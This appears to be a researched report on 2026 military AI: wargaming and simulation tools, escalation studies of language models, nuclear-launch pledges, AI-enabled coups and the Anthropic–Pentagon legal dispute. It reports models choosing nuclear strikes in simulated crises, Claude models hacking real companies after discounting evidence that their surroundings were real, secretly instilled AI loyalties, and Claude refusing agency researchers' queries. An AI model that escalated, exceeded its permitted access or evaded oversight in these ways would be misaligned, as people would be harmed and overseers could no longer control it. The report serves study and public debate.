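Less is public about Ender's Foundry. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to Congress in May, describes it as an advanced simulation environment for developing new tactics and improving how people and machines work together. It uses data from live exercises and involves DARPA. The statement includes no results. Using exercise data is promising because it gives the developers something real to compare their simulations with.

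The rules around these projects mostly reward speed. In the strategy, Defence Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. He also ordered officials to measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. He told officials to make new AI models available within 30 days of public release, so a planning tool's underlying model could change several times in the year it might take to test one version properly.

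The Air Force has kept AI in a more modest role in its own wargames. *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force) reports that the service used a new system, WarMatrix, in a two-week game with more than 150 participants in March 2026. AI sped up the analysis, while physics-based simulations informed the people who decided the outcomes. The players completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war, so even with AI the game ran at roughly half the speed of a real conflict. WarMatrix also records decisions and the evidence behind them, which lets people see later why a forecast was wrong. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior official said on 30 November that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years.

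### DeepSeek and 10,000 scenarios

According to a later Reuters report, a team at Xi'an Technological University in China made an even bolder claim about speed in May 2025. The team said its system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, had gone through 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The scenarios varied the terrain and the forces on each side. The team said conventional planners would have needed 48 hours.

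Neither number is a good measure of quality. In 48 hours, planners would have about 17 seconds for each of the 10,000 scenarios, which is too little to think through a battle. The system took about a two-hundredth of a second per scenario. At that speed, the language model probably set up the general form of the problem and ordinary software varied the numbers. That can be a sensible way to test assumptions, as in the Lanchester example, but it produces many variations on a few ideas rather than 10,000 different plans.

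The work came from a university, and its speed is not evidence that the Chinese military plans real operations this way. To make the scenarios useful, the researchers would also need good information about American or Taiwanese forces, and much of that is secret.

### Did Central Command simulate battles with Claude?

The best-known report of AI simulation in an actual war is a three-word phrase in The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The article, published as the bombing of Iran began, cited unnamed people who said that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and "simulating battle scenarios". Central Command declined to comment on specific systems.

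Those words could describe several things. Staff might have asked Claude to set up a scenario for an ordinary simulator, or to summarise the simulator's results. They might have had it play an Iranian commander and respond to American moves. Or they might have asked what Iran would do after a strike on its air defences and read the answer, with no simulator involved. An error in the first case would be a wrong number in a file that somebody could check, whereas an error in the last would be a persuasive paragraph with no underlying calculation to check.

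Anthropic has confirmed part of the story. On 26 February, two days before the war, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed "modeling and simulation" among the uses of Claude in the Pentagon and other national security agencies in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. A later statement from Anthropic repeated the list, which also includes operational planning. Both statements describe the Pentagon's work in general and do not show that Central Command simulated battles over Iran. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* summarises a second report, in which two sources confirmed that American forces had used Claude in the attack but did not confirm its use for simulation.

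The simulation claim is plausible, but the public does not know what staff simulated, whether the results influenced any decision, or whether they were right. Olson points out in *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how exactly?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column, that nobody has disclosed what Claude's tasks meant in practice, and nobody is required to. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whom Olson interviewed, suggests that governments could publish the broad outlines of such uses, especially the failures, without revealing operational details. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models, and the same questions apply to them.

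### Why speed and numbers don't validate a forecast

Tadross and Jonker write of using simulations to "validate" courses of action, but validation means checking a model against the world it is supposed to represent. A simulation can only show how a plan performs under the simulation's own assumptions. Similarly, the 97 per cent figure in DASH 3 measured whether plans were workable, and a plan with the right aircraft, enough fuel and suitable weapons can still lose.

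More runs make a forecast more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. If a plan succeeds in about half the runs, 100 runs give its success rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, 1,000 to within 3, and 10,000 to within 1. These margins apply only to the success rate inside the model. If Red has 1,050 soldiers but the model includes only 900, more runs won't correct the error.

Comparing more plans in a simulation can make the casualty estimate for the chosen plan more misleading. Suppose every plan would really result in 100 casualties, and the simulation's estimate for each is typically off by about 20 in either direction. With three plans to choose from, the one that looks best will appear to result in about 83 casualties on average. With 300 plans, that figure falls to a little over 40, because the software picks the plan whose errors happen to be the most favourable. The commander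 then goes into battle expecting less than half the true losses. In practice some plans really are better than others, so a wider search can also find a better one. But the more plans the software compares, the more sceptical a commander should be of its estimate for the plan it ranks first.

A better test is to try to reproduce past battles. In 1954 the American analyst J. H. Engel showed that equations like Lanchester's closely matched the daily American losses on Iwo Jima. But he worked out how effective each side had been from the records of the same battle, and a planner has to estimate that before the fighting starts. A fairer test would set the model's numbers using some battles and then forecast others.

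Armies can also compare forecasts with live exercises, as the data behind Ender's Foundry might allow, although exercises don't reproduce the fear of being killed. In real operations, staff can record each forecast beforehand and compare it with the result. If the forecasts are accurate, about 40 of every 50 missions given an 80 per cent chance of success should succeed. This would work well for small, frequent events such as strikes, refuelling and repairs, because a campaign of 13,000 targets produces thousands of results, but it would hardly work for the outcome of a whole war, which happens once.

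An unvalidated simulation can still help planners find assumptions they need to check. The 1905 wargame that found the British army would reach France too late was a single game, but it exposed an assumption about shipping that the Admiralty could then check. Blue's staff could use the Lanchester model in the same way. Its most useful result is that Blue stops winning when Red's strength reaches 1,000, so the intelligence staff need to rule out a Red force that large before anyone crosses the river.

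## Do AI advisers make escalation more likely?

Language models often choose to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but the rate varies too much between experiments to predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. No public record shows that AI advice has escalated a real conflict. The closest known case is the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran.

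AI could raise the violence or the stakes of a conflict in three main ways. A model might advise leaders to use more force than human advisers would. Software might speed up decisions so much that diplomats have no time to intervene. Or a government might fear that its rival's AI will find and destroy its forces, and attack first to avoid losing them. Researchers have tested models' advice in many wargames, but the arguments about speed and striking first are mostly theoretical.

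### The first wargames with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, describes the experiment that later studies built on. Each simulation had eight invented countries, all played by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points: no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

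The study scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a crisis. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in up to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent.

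The average scores depend heavily on the scale. A country would need 30 peace initiatives to cancel out one nuclear strike, so a few extreme choices can dominate the result. The simulations also had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have been more careful.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game. The 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan between a US aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game 80 times in each set-up, with one model simulating a whole team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models were less like the experts, with GPT-4 matching them on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine.

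The three models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways but not in all. All three were more likely than the experts to tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically.

The models handled instructions badly. In some games the president's orders listed three priorities: protecting American lives, protecting the ships, and avoiding escalation with China. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with these orders than without them, perhaps because avoiding escalation was listed last. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their behavior. That is a problem for planners who want a model to play a particular enemy commander in a battle simulation.

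### Payne's nuclear crises

These models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also used nuclear weapons in games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a war scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

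In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Sixteen games included threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The models had eight ways to make concessions and never chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. After nuclear threats or strikes, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

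GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents and miscommunication. Jacobs's TechSpot article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* misreports these accidents as decisions by the models. Accidents of this kind happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the opponent could not tell that they were accidents.

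Payne does not claim that governments plan to let models make nuclear decisions and calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Every game also ended with a winner, though a real nuclear war might not have one.

### Why do the results differ so much?

A small experiment later in 2026 produced much calmer games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first two versions, both sides set their own goals and avoided war. They tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration in the first version but not in the second, in which one country, Red, had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

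League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation more than the models' tendencies do. Other researchers attribute escalation to the training data, because the literature on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats than about backing down. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2024. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they accept that their results cannot settle the question.

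Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge, ran a much larger test. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised, added sentences to some prompts, and ran every prompt five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

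The models each recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of their answers, and recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their result does not show that 31 per cent is too high.

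In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) designed a game in which launching a nuclear strike was always the winning move. Only the model's country had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and Touchent told the model that its country's leaders expected to win. The model chose the last move after nine rounds of conflict. Touchent tested nine models in four languages and three scenarios, with 30 runs of each combination.

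The same model appears in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the experiments directly. GPT-5.2 might look restrained or reckless depending on which one a reader happens to see:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country that has limited time to win | 100% of games |
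| Touchent | Choose the final move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options in a single question | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, which explains part of the gap. A long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A 2 per cent chance on every turn, for example, adds up to about 33 per cent over 20 turns. But the length of a game can't explain a rate near 100 per cent on the single move in Touchent's game, where the rules and instructions made launching attractive.

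Even changes with no strategic meaning, such as the language of the prompt, can have large effects. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings leads the model to associate nuclear weapons with their victims. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

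Pressure in the prompt can also affect more recent models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that, in a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more when the researchers primed them with coercion. The paper defines escalation broadly, counting harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as well as military moves.

### Can better prompts and settings prevent it?

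If small changes can make models more aggressive, others should make them less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a simplified version of Rivera's game. They ran ten simulations for each change with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Having the model write down strategies for de-escalation before choosing its actions cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

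Their experiment is good evidence that a user can easily change a model's advice, but it covered only one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Restraint is not always good advice. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious and lost every game against the other models, because its opponents learned that they could pressure it.

A lower temperature also makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini gave the same answer in all five runs for 72 per cent of the escalation prompts, more than any other model. Gemini also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

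Inconsistent advice has its own dangers. Across all eight models, the five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat one time in five, and five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will get that suggestion. An officer who asks only once would not notice the disagreement, though a headquarters that compared the answers would.

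### Advice is not command

None of these games reproduces how governments say they use AI. A model can recommend a strike, but a leader must accept the recommendation, and human advisers may argue against it. Kahn and colleagues note that evidence on how armed forces interact with AI is still limited. Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results.

Advice can still shape a decision by changing the options that leaders discuss. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal. But their multiple-choice format left out some of the most useful advice, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private message. When the researchers added "None of the above" for a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and often proposed a combination of the listed options,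 such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

Rivera and colleagues' models escalated even when told that their actions would have real-world consequences. This is evidence against another reply, that models play a game recklessly because nothing in it is real. Newer evidence on this reply comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

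These hacking tests give reason to doubt that a model will become more cautious when the situation is real, though they are not evidence that it would recommend a war. If a headquarters used the same planning tool in exercises and in operations, staff would have to make clear to the model which one it was working on, and the model might still discount what they told it.

### Less time for diplomacy

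Good advice can also make a crisis harder to stop if both sides act on it too quickly. Suppose one country's drone sinks another's patrol boat by mistake, and officials need six hours to arrange a call between the two leaders. If each side takes 12 hours to prepare to retaliate, the leaders will speak before anyone hits back. If software cuts that to one hour, the two sides could exchange five strikes before the call.

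Escalation is a particular concern with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI could leave so little time in a crisis that governments would delegate launch decisions to it. The paper uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a test and cites an earlier article by Payne, who argued that software that assumed both sides would behave rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. The recordings of President Kennedy's advisers cover 43 hours of meetings, which leaders with one hour to respond could not have held.

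Armed forces want to decide faster. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI to help it act before its adversaries can. But Liao says there are still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Until researchers develop such scenarios, it will be hard to know where a safeguard would help most.

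Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile will land in 30 minutes and analysts need 20 to confirm the warning, leaders have 10 minutes left. Software that confirmed it in 5 minutes would leave them 25. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that AI may improve detection and analysis, but that some kinds of automation may leave less time for checking and political judgement.

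A missile's flight time is fixed, so faster analysis gives leaders more time to think. The main difference in the patrol-boat example is that there is no fixed deadline, and each side hurries because it expects the other to. Faster analysis then helps only if leaders use the time saved to talk, and each side may be afraid to wait.

### Fear of losing the forces first

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. If both can, neither gains much by attacking first, which strategists call crisis stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could weaken it. AI-based intelligence might locate missiles, warheads and submarines that a country relies on hiding. Autonomous weapons might then destroy them, or their command systems, before the country could respond.

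A simple calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose Red's leaders expect a war to cost them F if they strike first and S if Blue strikes first, and they put the probability of a Blue attack at p. If they wait, their expected cost is p × S. Striking first looks cheaper when:

p > F/S

If Red's forces are well hidden, being struck first is only slightly worse for Red than striking first. If Red's loss is 100 when it strikes first (F) and 105 when it is struck first (S), Red would attack only if it thought a Blue attack was more than 95 per cent likely. If Red came to believe that Blue's software could find most of Red's missiles, S might rise to 200, and the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. This could happen even if the software didn't work, because Red's decision depends on what it believes the software can do.

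The calculation leaves out many things, including the chance that a leader would refuse to start a nuclear war under any circumstances. Deterrence may also hold despite extensive surveillance. If Red had 100 missiles and Blue could destroy 90, the remaining ten might be enough to deter Blue.

The opposite argument is that better information makes leaders less afraid. If satellite images and software show Red that Blue is not preparing to attack, p falls, and Red has less reason to strike. In *AI in the nuclear fight?* (2026), an opinion article on the conservative site WorldNetDaily, Peters makes the related argument that AI could help leaders understand how a crisis might escalate, but says they must not leave the launch decision to a computer.

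Both arguments can be right. Blue's surveillance can reassure Blue that no attack is coming while convincing Red that its missiles are no longer safe. The effect on stability depends on what each side can see, what it can hide and how well it knows the other's capabilities. Tools that detect preparations for an attack without tracking individual launchers would be the least threatening, but a rival may not be able to tell which kind it faces.

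AI may also make threats more believable. Jacobs quotes James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen as saying that this could strengthen deterrence. Payne's games suggest that it could lead to either restraint or escalation. When two copies of Claude played each other, each rated the other's threats as highly credible. They used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, and the GPT-5.2 copies mostly believed each other's promises of restraint.

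### What the Iran war can and cannot test

The 2026 Iran war is the best-known case of a government using language models during a major conflict, but it offers little evidence about escalation. Nobody has disclosed what, if anything, American forces simulated with Claude. No public account shows that a model advised the American or Israeli government to start the war or widen it.

There is more evidence about speed. Officials said the Trump administration wanted its opening attack to paralyse Iran, which left little time for diplomacy once the bombing began. But political leaders chose the plan, and there is no public evidence that slower software would have delayed the attack or made talks more likely.

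The fast start also did not lead to a quick end. According to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, the conflict had become a frozen war by 19 November, with the United States and Iran blockading each other around the Strait of Hormuz. This doesn't fit the idea that fast targeting keeps escalating a war, although AI may have affected the outcome in ways that are not public.

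The war is a poor test of the first-strike argument, because Iran had no known nuclear weapons to protect. The attackers wanted to disable Iran's forces before Iran could use them, but militaries had that aim long before AI. Other governments may have concluded from the campaign that the United States can now find their forces more easily. If so, the effect would show in how they hide or disperse their weapons, possibly not until the next crisis.

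The incident with the Chinese ship is more directly relevant to the claim that better information calms a crisis. The danger came from false information about the cargo, which even a model with no tendency to favour force could have produced. Boarding the ship could have brought a nuclear-armed country into the dispute. The case shows how AI can raise the risk of escalation, although a person caught the error in time.

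### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the UK, France, India and Pakistan, leaving out Israel and North Korea. Scale AI's *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a summary published on 3 December, gives the same count.

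In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 similarly says that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a human decision-maker involved in using nuclear weapons. In September 2026, two of its supporters in Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, urged President Trump to get the same commitment from Xi, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*. Their letter did not allege that China had given AI the power to launch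 nuclear weapons.

Non-nuclear states have pushed for something firmer. Resolution 80/23, passed by the UN General Assembly in December 2025, says that only humans should control the systems that command nuclear weapons. According to Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source on this subject, the nuclear-armed states all withheld support and objected that the wording was vague.

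In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

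The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that he told CNBC humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work, which actions count as major, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

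All these promises are about who makes the decision. A president who ordered a launch after six minutes to consider an AI-written assessment would be keeping them. The promises would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they do not limit what an AI adviser may recommend or require that a leader have time to question the advice.

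## Could these uses concentrate power, and in whose hands?

AI lets a few people do military and intelligence work that used to take thousands, so it could give more power to a few officials, companies or countries. No public account of the wars in Iran, Gaza or Ukraine describes a government using AI to get around staff who would have refused an order. The best-documented struggle over control is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its model.

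### Fewer people who could refuse

A government needs many people to fight a war or repress its opponents, and any of them may refuse, leak or object. If each member of a targeting staff had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing an unlawful order, the chance that at least one would expose it is about 86 per cent for a staff of 2,000 and 2 per cent for a staff of 20, the size of the Army's Maven cell.

A smaller staff also changes what each person knows. Someone in a staff of 2,000 may see only one photograph or one set of coordinates and have no idea that anything is wrong, while each person in a cell of 20 sees much more of the operation. If that raised each person's chance of objecting to 5 per cent, and they decided independently, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one objection. But real people don't act independently, and a leader can find 20 loyal people much more easily than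 2,000.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to the seizure of a whole state. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If AI could do those jobs, a leader would no longer need these people's cooperation. The report is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three dangers:

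- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone who builds an AI system could secretly train it to serve them. Such a loyalty would be hard to detect, and the system might pass it on to later systems that it helped to build, including military ones.
- A few people in a company or government could have sole access to much stronger AI than anyone else, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

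Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to plot a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but fears that their own governments will misuse it. He worries mainly about autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI strategists. He warns that these tools need so few operators that they could bypass the safeguards that stop armies and spy agencies from turning on their own people. He includes AI companies among those who might abuse them.

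Both arguments depend on how capable AI becomes and how soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that if progress continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, though he accepts that this is not certain. Maven is far from replacing an army. It shortens the staff work before a strike, but people still approve the strike, fly the aircraft and load the missiles.

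Access to powerful AI is already restricted to a mild degree. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave government partners access. Restricting such a model to keep it from criminals is sensible, but it conflicts with one of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose, sharing the most capable systems among several independent groups.

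### What still stands in the way

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For an army, this would mean rewriting procedures, retraining people and settling who answers for mistakes before software able to do an officer's job could replace the officer.

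The Iran campaign supports part of this. Thousands of people had collected the intelligence behind the target lists, and ships and aircraft still needed crews. Insiders also still disclose information. Officials told reporters about the Minab investigation while the Pentagon was withholding its report, and six Israeli officers described Lavender. But they spoke too late to prevent the strikes.

Leaders can also speed up organisational change, as the Pentagon did with Maven, and they can weaken checks without AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, used an ordinary staffing decision to cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Institutions can slow a leader down only if they keep enough staff and authority, and courts are one of the few that a defence secretary cannot simply cut.

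### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

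The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

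The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about two episodes in their negotiations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. Press reports identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). The record before the California court doesn't show what the executive's concern was. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

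On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

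Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal decision, dated 3 March, was based on a four-page memo by Michael. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

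Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
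| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes, the government retaliated against a critic | No, the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | A chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Result | Label struck down, with a permanent injunction | Label upheld by two judges to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to Claude, and could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, so it could not enforce them technically. The government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had wanted to make an example of the company.

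The appeals judges looked at Claude's training instead. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" how the product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with what Judge Gregory Katsas called "noble intentions". According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The California record includes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version made for national security work.

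On the speech question, the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that the word covers only subversive or deceptive conduct.

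The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The California injunction still blocks the other label, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

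The full court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects that it will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, so a private company should not have a veto. It also argues that an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) says a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that is critical to a mission.

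On television in November, Michael also said that Anthropic bars the use of Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState is sympathetic to the administration, but its account seems to contradict the claim about weapons. It reports that Anthropic has allowed weapons development and refuses only the two contested uses.

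Anthropic argues that the military makes the military decisions, but a company may refuse to sell a product for work the product can't do safely. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI can do with data on Americans, so "lawful" uses may include some that Congress never considered. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

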